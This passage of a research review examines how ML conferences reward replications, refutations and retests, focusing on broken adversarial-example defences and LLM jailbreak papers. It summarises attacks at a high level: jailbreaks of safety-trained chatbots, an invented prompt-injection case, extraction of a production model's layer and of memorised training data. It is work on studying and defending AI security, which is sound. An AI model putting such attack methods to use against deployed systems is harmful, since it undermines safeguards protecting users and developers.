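Xu and colleagues sorted 50,289 ICLR submissions into topics and found that papers with the same score had different chances of acceptance depending on their research area. Overall acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for papers on recognition to 46.0% for papers on radiance fields, a way of reconstructing three-dimensional scenes. Among papers with an average score of about 5, the five most successful topics had an average acceptance rate of 52.6% and the five least successful 6.6%. These are the extremes; in 2026, the median gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points.

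The study also compared ten fast-growing topics, such as AI agents and mathematical reasoning, with ten established ones, such as transfer learning.

| Topics | Accepted in 2025 | Accepted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fast-growing topics | 40.5% | 32.5% |
| Ten established topics | 27.5% | 24.6% |
| All ICLR papers | 32.2% | 28.5% |

In 2026 the two groups had almost the same median score, 4.29 and 4.22, so reviewers' scores do little to explain that year's gap. Area chairs may prefer newer subjects, or newer subjects may attract work that is stronger in ways the scores don't capture. Success could also make a topic grow, if authors move into topics where they have seen papers do well. If a new subject does help a paper, one that repeats an old test on a new kind of AI agent might benefit.

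Xu and colleagues do not discuss acceptance rates for safety or robustness. The closest topic they report is reducing hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. ICLR accepted 28.7% of papers on that topic in 2026, almost exactly the average. Papers in a category for fairness and societal questions did especially badly in 2024, but the category existed for only one year and its vague definition may explain the result. Neither result shows that robustness papers are accepted less often. Even an acceptance rate for robustness papers would combine new attacks with retests of old ones, so it could not show whether reviewers treat the two differently.

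The researchers tested several explanations for the differences in acceptance rates between topics. Acceptance rates did not tend to fall in fast-growing topics, as they would if weak papers were flooding into popular areas. How often a topic's paper titles used words such as "novel" or "breakthrough" had almost no correlation with its acceptance rate (about 0.01). This comparison is between whole topics, so it cannot show whether a boastful title helps an individual author.

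The 2026 scores need particular caution. ICLR (2026) describes how someone used a security flaw to collect information about the authors, reviewers and area chairs of many submissions. Reports of collusion, threats and harassment followed, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. The organisers restored every score to its value before the authors had responded, stopped the discussion and assigned new area chairs, who had to estimate how the discussion would have ended. Decisions that year may therefore have depended less than usual on the recorded scores.

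### Too new as well as not new enough

Studies of other sciences conflict on whether reviewers reward novelty. In *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found that very novel papers tended to appear in less prestigious journals. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that evaluators of medical research proposals gave lower scores to highly novel ideas. But Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) found that more novel manuscripts submitted to journals had a better chance of acceptance.

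The type of decision may explain some of the difference. Someone who evaluates a proposal has to guess whether an unusual idea will work, whereas a journal reviewer can see what happened when the authors tried it. Conference reviewers in machine learning also read finished work, so Teplitskiy's result may apply better to them. Wang and colleagues studied only papers that some journal had accepted, so they could not measure rejection directly.

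These researchers used different definitions of novelty. Wang's and Teplitskiy's teams measured it by looking for unusual combinations of journals in a paper's references. Such measures depend on which journals they include. In *Deep Learning in Science* (2020), papers using deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, averaged 0.81 on a measure of this kind, against 0.74 for other papers. Without references to computer-science journals, the deep-learning papers scored lower than the others. A retest of a chatbot would cite much the same papers as earlier tests, so it would score as conventional even if its result were surprising.

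Reviewers may prefer moderate novelty, with a paper's chances rising as it becomes more original and falling once it is too unfamiliar to assess with confidence. This would fit the penalty Boudreau found for highly novel proposals and another of Teplitskiy's findings, that manuscripts did better when most of their references were conventional. In machine learning, 88% of the papers that Birhane and colleagues studied emphasised building on past work and 77% emphasised novelty, so most did both.

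ICLR's old novelty scores would not be enough to test this idea, because a reviewer who finds a paper too strange is more likely to call it unconvincing and mark down its correctness than to give it a high novelty score. A test would need a measure of novelty that doesn't come from the people deciding whether to accept the paper.

If reviewers do prefer moderate novelty, a student could improve a retest's chance of acceptance by adding a modest new element, such as an explanation of why one safeguard failed. But the extra work might take too long to be worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, a two-month retest with a 25% chance of acceptance earned more credit per month than a new method. If the retest needed the explanation to reach that 25%, and the explanation earned no extra credit, the retest would lose its advantage once the explanation took more than about twelve days.

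## What happens to replications and refutations

Adding an explanation can make a retest seem more original. According to Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), researchers may add complexity to new methods for the same reason. They argued that reviewers value technical novelty so highly that researchers often change several parts of a method at once and report only that the new version works better. Unless someone removes the changes one at a time, nobody can tell which helped.

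In one example, researchers re-examined a series of improvements in language models that others had attributed to elaborate new designs. They found that the improvements came from better-chosen settings. When they tuned the designs equally carefully, one that had hardly changed since 1997 did best.

Sculley and colleagues similarly complained at ICLR the same year that results had improved faster than standards of evidence, and described cases where this had slowed progress. Both papers argued from examples, so they could not show how common the problem was. Lipton and Steinhardt took some of their examples from their own work, and acknowledged that standards for reproducibility were far higher than a decade earlier.

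### Machine learning against standard fluid simulations

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, measured how common one such problem was in a single field. Engineers who want to know how air flows over a wing solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure vary across space and time. Standard methods of solving them can be slow, so many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim looked for every article up to April 2023 that compared the speed of a network with that of a standard method on equations related to fluids. Of the 82 they found, 76 (93%) claimed that the network outperformed the standard method, and four that it did worse.

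McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the 76 comparisons were fair. A fair comparison has to use equal accuracy or equal running time, because anyone can speed up a standard method by accepting a rougher answer. Suppose a network takes one second to reach an answer with a 5% error, and a standard program takes 100 seconds to get the error down to 0.1%. If the standard program could reach a 5% error in half a second, it would be faster than the network at that accuracy. The standard method must also be efficient for the equation being solved. In 60 of the 76 articles (79%), the comparison broke at least one of these rules, so the network was compared with what McGreivy and Hakim call a weak baseline.

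McGreivy and Hakim repeated the experiments in ten articles with a stronger baseline, and the standard method performed better in seven. One network originally reported as up to a thousand times faster was ten times slower than the stronger baseline. Another was still faster, but by a factor of seven instead of a thousand.

Nine of the ten most cited articles among the 76 had weak baselines. The top two each had more than 900 citations by July 2023, so many other researchers had a reason to check them.

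Researchers also seem to underreport unfavourable comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 articles that used a technique known to be slower than standard methods. Only 8% of these mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard methods.

The two physicists themselves judged whether the baselines were weak, though they gave authors the benefit of the doubt when unsure. They call their finding about unreported results evidence rather than proof, and they don't know whether other uses of machine learning in physics have the same problems. They blame a preference for novel and positive results, but also a lack of expertise in numerical methods among machine-learning researchers. That lack of expertise could lead a reviewer to miss a weak baseline even if the reviewer didn't care about novelty.

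McGreivy was once optimistic about AI in physics but got disappointing results when he tried it on real problems, according to an introduction to his essay *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*. He and Hakim published their ten replications in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a prominent journal, as part of a review of a whole field. They might have had more trouble publishing ten separate papers, because each would have corrected only one article.

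### Four refutations of defences

Refutations are easiest to compare in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model make a mistake, such as a stop sign with misleading stickers. By 2024, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini had broken more than 30 published defences against such inputs.

In 2018, Carlini, Anish Athalye and David Wagner examined the defences that ICLR had accepted that year. Carlini (2020) recalled in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that most did nothing to make models more robust and only made their weaknesses harder to find with the usual tests. The team developed new techniques to show this, and their paper won a best paper award at ICML.

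Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and broke them all. Nearly all the original authors had already tried attacks designed for their own defence. This time the team needed no new techniques. They thought earlier refutations had taught readers too little, because most described only the attack that finally worked. So they explained how they had analysed each defence, starting from their first reading of the paper. NeurIPS accepted their paper.

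The same year, Carlini (2020) broke a single defence in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*. The defence planted deliberate weaknesses in a model to detect anyone who exploited them. Carlini reduced the detection rate of the basic version to zero. His paper is a preprint, but the defence's creators changed their method in response, in the paper they published at CCS, a leading security conference.

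Carlini (2024) broke Sabre, a defence that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy had accepted. He explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that reviewers could have seen that something was wrong without running any code. Sabre's reported accuracy at recognising handwritten digits was more than 60%, even when an attacker could turn every image into the same plain grey square. With ten digits to choose from, no system can get more than about 10% of identical squares right.

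Carlini reduced the defence's accuracy to zero by changing one line of the authors' code. The authors responded with a new component that their paper had not described, and he broke that too. He then emailed them six times in six weeks for details of a further fix, and appealed to the conference's organisers, without success. He published his account two weeks before the conference. When the fix arrived later that month, it also failed. He added only a short note because there was "nothing new to learn from this third break".

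### What the published refutations offered

These histories suggest that a refutation may need to give readers something they can use beyond the papers it refutes, such as a method or a general lesson, before a leading conference will accept it. A more recent example is *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, which ICLR accepted in 2025, according to *Carlini, Nicholas*, ML Anthology's list of his conference papers. It is about attempts to protect artists' work from image generators by altering the images slightly, and its title is a conclusion about the whole approach.

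| Refutation | What it refuted | What else it offered | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Most of the ICLR 2018 defences | New techniques for testing defences | ICML, with a best paper award |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Thirteen defences | A guide to testing defences | NeurIPS |
| Carlini, 2020 | Honeypots | Little beyond the break itself | Preprint |
| Carlini, 2024 | Sabre | Advice to reviewers, in the blog post | Preprint and blog post |
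| Hönig and colleagues, 2025 | Protections for artists' images | A conclusion about the whole approach | ICLR |

Carlini was an author of all five, so his skill or reputation cannot explain the difference. He also doesn't have trouble publishing attacks in general. On his home page, he lists six best paper awards for such work, three of them from ICML.

But the two preprints are weak evidence about reviewers, because there is no public sign that Carlini submitted either to a conference. The bibliography dblp lists the Honeypots paper only as a preprint, as it would whether reviewers had rejected it or never seen it. In his account of Sabre, Carlini describes appeals to the authors and organisers but no submission of his own. He called the attack "so simple so as to be entirely uninteresting", and he wanted people to know about it before the conference, which was two weeks away, while peer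 review would have taken months.

The table also can't separate the effect of drawing a general lesson from that of covering many targets, because the three refutations at conferences covered several defences or tools and the two preprints covered one each. A better test would compare a paper that breaks a dozen defences but draws no lesson to one that breaks a single defence and draws an important lesson. The 2020 papers show that a refutation can succeed without new techniques. Carlini wrote that there was no "new deep lesson" in how the thirteen defences had failed, since they had the same flaws as earlier ones. He and his colleagues made their work useful to other researchers by explaining how to find those flaws.

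Evidence from other parts of machine learning also fits the hypothesis. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Rishabh Agarwal and others re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Many of the methods were not the improvements their authors had claimed. Agarwal's team also recommended better statistics for future comparisons, and won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS in 2021.

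Some reviewers have said they want more than criticism. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, whose group studies how neural networks differ from human vision, has published extracts from reviews of his work. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that one paper "does not suggest a model for object recognition that is closer to human behavior". An ICLR reviewer would have preferred a paper that proposed fixes for the problem it described, and a reviewer for a biology journal also asked for a new model. Bowers chose these extracts to support a complaint, so they don't show how often reviewers say such things or whether the papers had other weaknesses.

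If reviewers do want a general lesson, refuters have a reason to wait until they can report several failures together. This may make a better paper, but the findings take longer to reach people who rely on the defences. The oldest of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke dated from 2018.

### Corrections that stay informal

Some people find an error and never write a paper about it. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a new optimiser, a procedure for adjusting a model during training. Its developers claimed that it beat a widely used one, but another researcher found that they had not tuned the older optimiser properly. He said publicly that the research community would not value a paper about this, and described the error only on Twitter. This is unusually direct evidence that a researcher didn't write up a correction because he expected no credit for it.

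Authors have even less reason to refute their own work. Carlini pointed out in 2020 that someone who has spent six months building a defence gains nothing by trying hard to break it, because success would leave them with a negative result they could not publish. He didn't accuse anyone of testing badly on purpose. Good tests take time, and authors have little reason to run them unless reviewers demand it.

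By 2024 Carlini thought that hundreds or even thousands of people could break defences, and found it "wild" that dozens of them weren't competing to do so. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next flawed defence at a top security conference before he did. A lack of credit may explain why so few people try, but people who publish refutations also risk making enemies. Several people he respects had tried to talk him out of publishing his post about Sabre.

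The large machine-learning conferences do little to help readers find corrections. Schaeffer and colleagues note that these conferences have no editors who can retract an accepted paper and no way to attach a correction to one. Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has publicly said that the other's results were not reproducible, but a reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

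ICLR lets anyone comment on submissions, though comments may have little effect. Schaeffer accused researchers who submitted a paper to ICLR 2025 of suppressing evidence against their claims. The area chair rejected the paper, but someone more senior overruled the decision, and ICLR selected the paper for a special presentation. Schaeffer and his colleagues concede that each of their stories, including this one, probably has two sides.

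Even when researchers write up a correction, it may reach fewer people than the original paper. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) compares two papers about enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. The first describes a model trained on a database of 22 million enzymes and used to predict the functions of about 450 others. It reports that all three predictions tested in the laboratory were right. *Nature Communications* published the paper, which has had 22,000 views.

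The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied one of those three enzymes more than a decade earlier and knew that the prediction was wrong. She and her colleagues then checked the rest. The database already listed 135 of the supposedly new results, and another 148 repeated the same few functions implausibly often. They posted their findings as a preprint, which by June 2025 had a fraction of the original paper's views and citations.

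Comparing a critique's citations with those of the original paper exaggerates the penalty for correcting others. The original has been available for longer, and readers who want to use a new model may have no interest in a critique of it. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique with only 2% as many citations as the original, but that original was very prominent. It would be fairer to compare a critique with an average paper of the same age that presents new work on the same subject.

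### Whether researchers cite reliable papers more

Replications and refutations would matter more for researchers' careers if others stopped citing work that failed. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared papers in psychology, economics and the social sciences that other teams had tried to replicate, and concluded in 2021 that those that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded.

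Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data and disagreed with their conclusion. They had used a statistical model that assumes the variance of the citation counts equals the mean, but the mean was 438 and the variance was 504,639, because a few papers had very large numbers of citations. They had also reported using 80 papers, but their data contained 139 entries, and Raff could not work out which to leave out even with their help.

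When Raff reran the analysis with all 139 entries, he never found that papers that failed to replicate had more citations. But his results depended on where he got the citation counts. With Google Scholar's counts, there was no clear relationship between replication and citations. With Semantic Scholar's, the papers that replicated had more citations. He attributed this to combining fields with different citation habits. If economists cite one another less than psychologists do, for example, and more economics papers replicate, replicable papers will seem to be cited less even if replication makes no difference within either field.

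Raff analysed the fields separately and looked at citations year by year. He found no relationship between replication and citations in the three original fields, whichever source he used. In medicine, which he added, papers that replicated had more citations.

Raff also examined machine-learning papers that he had tried to reproduce for an earlier study. The papers he could reproduce had higher citation rates than the others, as did papers whose authors had released their code. In the cancer studies that Romero described, by contrast, papers that failed to replicate had about as many citations as those that replicated. Raff had mostly chosen the machine-learning papers because they interested him, so they may not be typical. Clear writing also makes a paper easier to reproduce and to build on, so reproducibility itself may not have caused the higher citation rates.

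Neither of Raff's analyses measures what people gain by checking someone else's paper. Even if reliable papers get more citations, a student who confirms that another researcher's method works may mostly help its inventor. Raff's work also doesn't show that refutations reduce citations. A researcher could test this by comparing each refuted paper's yearly citations before and after the refutation with those of similar papers that were never refuted.

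### The same complaint in software engineering

Software engineers also publish much of their research at conferences, the largest of which is the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE). *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (Massacci and Mbaka, 2026) collects 53 statements about novelty, rigour and replication from a survey of the field. One respondent wrote that "Too much effort goes into chasing 'new' rather than consolidating our knowledge." Another said that reviewers are reluctant to accept replications, or more evidence on questions already studied, because they don't regard the results as new.

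Massacci and Mbaka describe a vicious circle in which reviewers don't value negative results, so people who want to show that an idea is wrong must also invent something new. The next team that wants to check that invention faces the same demand. This argument is close to the hypothesis about refuted defences, except that they think the demand for novelty stops errors from being corrected at all. They want to split each study into a proposal and a separate report of results that any team could submit.

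Other respondents had the opposite complaint, that reviewers cared too much about thorough testing and resisted new ideas. Massacci and Mbaka say that many more respondents complained about the neglect of replications, but they give no percentages, and people who answer such a survey may be unusually dissatisfied.

Refutations do get published in software engineering. Massacci and Mbaka note that new papers show every year that earlier results in research on finding software flaws with machine learning were fundamentally wrong. Some of the field's conferences have special sessions for replications and negative results, but Massacci and Mbaka say these papers are not in the main track and sometimes not even in the proceedings.

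### Whether more replications deserve review

Many replications and failed experiments would teach other researchers very little. Lee (2026) argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that scientists should publish more of their failures, partly so that language models can search them. But even he warns that a large number of careless reports could be worse than the current lack of reports. He thinks a well-designed experiment with a negative result is almost always informative, but he would publish an experiment that failed because of a design mistake only if the mistake is common.

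By that standard, Carlini's first break of Sabre was worth publicising, because the paper contained errors that reviewers had also missed the year before. The third break mattered mainly to people thinking of using Sabre. A note on a web page was enough for them, and asking several experts to review a full paper about it would have been hard to justify.

Reviewers have limited time for replications. If each of the 5,290 main-track papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 led to one replication, and four people reviewed each replication, the conference's 20,518 reviewers would each have to read about one more paper on top of roughly four. That is a lot to ask when conferences already struggle to find enough qualified reviewers.

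Refutations can be particularly hard to review, because a reviewer has to understand the original work well enough to judge a dispute about it. Carlini estimated in 2020 that each of the main machine-learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 defence papers, so some inevitably went to reviewers who were not experts in testing them. Those reviewers would be no better qualified to assess a refutation. A mistaken refutation could also damage the reputation of someone whose work was sound, which is a good reason to review refutations carefully.

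But accepting unreliable papers also wastes time, much of it for people outside the conference. Suppose 200 research groups each spend a week trying a method that doesn't work. Together they lose almost four years, while one replication might have taken a month of work and a few days of reviewers' time. Conferences could therefore reserve space for replications of results that many people rely on and have some reason to doubt, such as those in the most cited articles in McGreivy and Hakim's review.

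Some of this checking may eventually need less expert time. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that testing defences could not be automated, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. ML Anthology lists a 2025 ICML paper by Carlini, Tramèr and others that introduced a benchmark for how well AI systems can break defences by themselves. If such systems become reliable, authors could use them before submitting a defence and reviewers before accepting it, so fewer published defences would need refuting.

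## Which reports of vulnerabilities get published

Leading conferences accept many attack papers, whose main contribution is a way to make a model fail. Counting these papers gives some idea of how well attack papers fare in general, but not of whether a student could publish a test of known jailbreaks on a new chatbot.

### More attacks than defences

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the attack and defence papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy. Attack papers were those that mainly found, demonstrated, improved or evaluated a way to exploit a weakness, and defence papers were those that mainly prevented or detected such exploitation. Excluding duplicates, the surveys cited 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers.

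The ratio of attack papers to defence papers varied by venue. Security venues had published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers, a ratio of 2.10. The ratio was 1.12 at AI venues and below 1 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Security and Privacy | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
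| CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |

The low ratios at the three machine-learning conferences might mean that their reviewers prefer researchers who build things to those who break them, or they might result from the choice of surveys. One survey covers certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input won't change a model's answer. It cites 162 defence papers and only 19 attacks, and much of that work is mathematical and probably appeared at machine-learning conferences. Another survey, about attacks on models whose inner workings the attacker can't see, cites 172 attack papers and five defences.

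With duplicates included, the 16 surveys together cite 1.40 attack papers per defence paper. Removing the survey on certified robustness raises the ratio to 1.92, and removing the one on unseen models instead lowers it to 1.10. Zhang also looked at 21 other surveys and could calculate a ratio for 15 of them. Those ratios averaged 2.15 and ranged from about 0.3 to 5.1.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) counts papers directly, which avoids the problem of choosing surveys. It covers evasion, meaning attacks that use adversarial examples. In 2023, IEEE Security and Privacy and USENIX Security together accepted 21 attack papers on evasion and four defence papers.

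Neither count includes rejected papers, so neither can show how reviewers treat attacks. Suppose a conference accepts 60 of 300 attack papers and 30 of 100 defence papers. It publishes two attacks for every defence, even though its reviewers accepted a smaller share of the attacks (20%, compared with 30% of the defences). A survey is also unlikely to mention a retest that few papers have cited.

Zhang's labels also do not distinguish new attacks from retests, because a paper that only evaluates a known attack counts as an attack paper. Zhang put benchmarks in a separate category and left them out of the analysis. Researchers often build benchmarks to run known attacks on many models, so the count may miss one of the main ways retests get published.

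### Why attacks may be easier to publish

A paper on an attack has to show only that something can go wrong, while a paper on a defence has to persuade reviewers at least that the defence holds against any attack they can think of. Zhang argues that reviewers therefore accept attacks tested under favourable conditions but expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making those models slower or less useful.

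Reviewers can also reject a defence without saying how they would break it. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* describes a defence that ICLR rejected in 2020 because reviewers considered it "a simple extension of gradient masking". Gradient masking makes a model's weaknesses harder to find without removing them. The defence's authors asked how to design a more effective attack to test it, and got no answer. The reviewers had some reason for suspicion, since Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they examined that year. But the reviewers' comment also objects that the defence only extends older work, and an experiment could have tested whether the defence worked but could not have answered that objection.

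Attack papers might also outnumber defence papers because researchers have to understand how systems fail before they can protect them. Zhang takes this explanation seriously but objects that the gap should then have narrowed as the field matured, whereas it opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. The data are inconclusive. The gap does narrow after 2022, but Zhang doesn't trust the later figures because recent papers have had less time to get into surveys. The gap could also have widened simply because researchers were publishing more papers of both kinds.

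Whatever the cause, new attacks do well enough, at least at security conferences. That leaves the papers whose attack is already known.

### Four kinds of finding

Reports that a model can fail differ in what they add to earlier work. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of finding | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| New class of vulnerability | Researchers discover that a chatbot can take orders from a web page it was only asked to summarise | The weakness |
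| New method for a known class | A team automates the search for jailbreaks and finds more of them than earlier teams did | The attack |
| Known method on a newly deployed system | A student tries published jailbreaks on a chatbot released that week | The system and the measurement |
| Retest after a patch | She tries them again after the developer announces a fix | The measurement |

Many papers combine several of these. A student testing a new chatbot may have to adapt an old jailbreak to make it work, and reviewers could disagree about whether the adapted version is a new method.

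Zhang put the labelled papers online, so someone could sort the 644 attack papers into these kinds. If almost none were retests, researchers either rarely write retests or have trouble publishing them. The keyword categories in *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020), which analyses ICLR submissions, would not help, because one of them covers both "adversarial attack" and "adversarial training", a common defence.

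### What makes a jailbreak worth a paper

Javier Rando's essay *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, presented at ICLR in 2025, argues that researchers should write fewer jailbreak papers. He thinks many of them now report a slightly higher success rate than the last paper without explaining why models fail. He compares this to the years researchers spent competing for better accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

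Rando is most interested in new classes of vulnerability. He calls a better attack on a known weakness "not very interesting academically". As evidence, he points out that researchers still measure robustness with GCG, a jailbreak method from 2023, even though other teams have published slightly stronger versions. He also compares jailbreaks with buffer overflows, a software flaw in which a program writes more data than it has room for. He says security researchers did not write hundreds of similar papers after the first famous one on how to exploit them.

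Rando sees little value in showing that a slightly changed attack gets past a patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. He is more open to tests of newly deployed systems, provided they have been trained to resist jailbreaks or can fail in new ways. Testing another version of a familiar chatbot would be harder to justify than testing an AI agent that can send emails, which can do harm that an ordinary chatbot can't.

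Zhang thinks that authors can often make a publishable contribution by applying a known technique to a new target, so attackers can write another paper about each new model or product. Zhang's example is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular item was in a model's training data. An earlier survey described a surge of membership inference papers about language models after the release of the GPT family, and found that many had weak or flawed tests.

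Zhang and Rando disagree less than they seem to, because Zhang describes what researchers can publish, while Rando mostly discusses which papers are worth writing. Rando complains that similar-looking jailbreak papers keep appearing at conferences, so reviewers must be accepting at least some of them. Neither counted papers of each kind, so both views rest on experience and examples.

Zhang and Rando differ about how much a new target adds to a paper. If Zhang is right about reviewers, the student could submit her test of a chatbot released this week as it stands, but if reviewers agree with Rando, she also needs a surprising result.

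She may get around the problem by changing the jailbreaks slightly, so that her paper contains a new method as well as a new measurement. Many of the papers that annoy Rando may have started this way. But the change makes her result harder to use. Suppose that 40% of the published jailbreaks worked on the company's previous chatbot and 50% of her improved ones work on the new one. The new chatbot may be less safe, or her jailbreaks may just be better. A hospital choosing between the two versions would learn more if she had used the old jailbreaks on both. She could report results for both sets, but a reviewer has little reason to ask for the old set if the new method justifies the paper.

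### Why a successful patch is hard to report

Suppose a developer announces that it has fixed a weakness, but the student finds that the old jailbreaks still work, or work with small changes. Rando would not be surprised, because by his reasoning a patch is unlikely to remove a weakness altogether.

That result would be much harder to establish, because even if she tries a thousand jailbreaks and they all fail, a reviewer can still ask whether another would work. The asymmetry Zhang describes between attacks and defences therefore applies to retests too. Reviewers can easily believe a retest that finds a failure, but they may consider it unoriginal. A retest that finds no failure is more surprising but gives them more to doubt.

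She can avoid some of the difficulty by making a smaller claim. If 40 of 100 published jailbreaks worked before the patch and two work afterwards, she has shown that the patch stops most of the ones that had worked. She hasn't shown that the chatbot is secure, but a customer worried about people copying jailbreaks from the internet would find the figure useful. Researchers like Rando are more interested in determined attackers who write new jailbreaks.

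Some of Rando's colleagues think he undervalues incremental jailbreak papers, which they say train newcomers and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but would still send those newcomers to more promising problems where he can. Others argued that systems are becoming more robust in practice. He accepts that too, though he attributes most of the improvement to closed products with many components, and says that people have broken every one of them in some way. A retest of these products would not be original, but if they are improving, somebody has to measure by how much.

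### How an old idea won a prize

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) won a best paper award at ICML 2024, which is the best evidence that machine-learning conferences value attacks on real products. The paper showed that outsiders could extract one layer of commercial language models whose developers keep the inner workings secret. It described its attack as the first to get precise information of this sort from such models.

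In a post with the same title (2024), the team explain that they found the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it. In October 2023 they realised it would work on the services through which companies such as OpenAI sell access to their models. They had a working version in November and told the companies in December. After the standard 90 days Google changed its service, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper came out on 11 March, and Carlini and colleagues gave a talk on it at ICML that summer.

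An attack method can go unused for three years and then win a prize once its inventors find a deployed product it works on. This counts against any claim that machine-learning reviewers look down on practical targets. But the method was still new to everyone else when the paper appeared. Another group that tried the published attack on a different company's service would be using a known method on a new target, and the prize is little guide to how reviewers would judge that work.

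According to the team's post, companies such as Anthropic had never offered the feature that the attack relied on, so those companies' services were not vulnerable. This finding would have been difficult to publish alone, but in a paper about a successful attack it helped explain which design choices matter.

### Slower routes to a main track

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, November 2023) showed that outsiders could recover text that language models had memorised from their training data. Existing techniques worked on models that had not been trained to behave like chatbots. For ChatGPT, the team needed a new attack, which made it release training data 150 times as often as in normal use.

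Well over a year later, ICLR published a version of this work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract presents "two novel attacks" on models trained to follow instructions safely, while the 2023 abstract announced one new attack and also described what existing techniques could do. One of the new authors was Rando, whose essay appeared at the same conference.

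The change of emphasis is consistent with reviewers caring more about new attacks than about new uses of old ones. It could also have happened because chatbots trained to behave safely had become the most important target by 2025, and the old techniques didn't work well on them. The delay doesn't show that reviewers had turned the paper down either, because the authors may have spent the time developing the second attack.

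Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, came closer to testing familiar weaknesses on new systems. They tailored their attacks to each model and reported a 100% success rate, as judged by GPT-4, on models including GPT-4o and one specially trained to resist GCG. They posted the preprint in April 2024 and presented the work at an ICML workshop that summer, and ICLR accepted it for 2025.

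The paper's title describes its attacks as "simple", so reviewers evidently didn't require an elaborate method. The paper also covered at least a dozen models and tested a claim of robustness, as Rando wants attackers to do. A student who gets 40% of published jailbreaks to work on one chatbot has a much weaker case for publication, even if both papers are partly tests on new systems.

An attack can also become well known without first appearing in a conference's main track. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for producing jailbreaks automatically. The paper appeared online in October 2023 and at a NeurIPS workshop later that year. By 24 February 2025, it had 495 citations, according to *Lecture 11B* (Tittelbaugh, 2025), a class presentation about the paper.

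In 2024, NeurIPS accepted *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2024) for its main track. The paper presents another automated method that needs no access to the inner workings of the chatbots it attacks. Rando considers papers like this, which present a new method for a known class of vulnerability, the least worth writing, but the acceptance shows that at least some of them satisfy reviewers at the most selective conferences. Authors may choose a workshop to get quick feedback, so the two papers' publication histories don't show that reviewers judged Mehrotra's method to be better than Chao's.

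All these papers were accepted, and several have well-known authors. Reviewers might have rejected an ordinary retest by an unknown student, so these papers show only that reviewers will accept attacks on deployed models and, sometimes, better attacks on known weaknesses.

### Old attacks with a new one added

Tests of known attacks get into main tracks as parts of larger papers. Carlini's *List of Publications* includes several papers that first show that existing attacks work badly in some new setting, then introduce an attack that works better.

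"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?", which NeurIPS accepted in 2023, tested whether existing attacks could reliably make chatbots produce harmful text. The attacks could not do so for chatbots that accept only text, but attacks using pictures worked on models that also accept them. The negative result would have been useful on its own, but reviewers could have objected that better text attacks were bound to come. The researchers thought so too, and the picture attack gave the paper a positive finding and some support for that guess.

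ICML accepted a paper with a similar structure the same year. Attacks that worked on an image-recognition model alone were up to seven times less effective when the model was part of a larger system that processed the images first. Carlini and his co-authors explained why, and developed attacks that worked about as well on the whole system as the old ones had on the model alone. For people who run such systems, processing the images first therefore offers some protection against the old attacks but little against the new ones.

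Neither case proves that the paper needed its new attack to be accepted, because nobody submitted either paper without one. But a student could try to publish a test of known jailbreaks in the same way, as the first half of a paper that ends with a new attack of her own. If she couldn't think of a new attack, the test might never be published.

### What security reviewers look for

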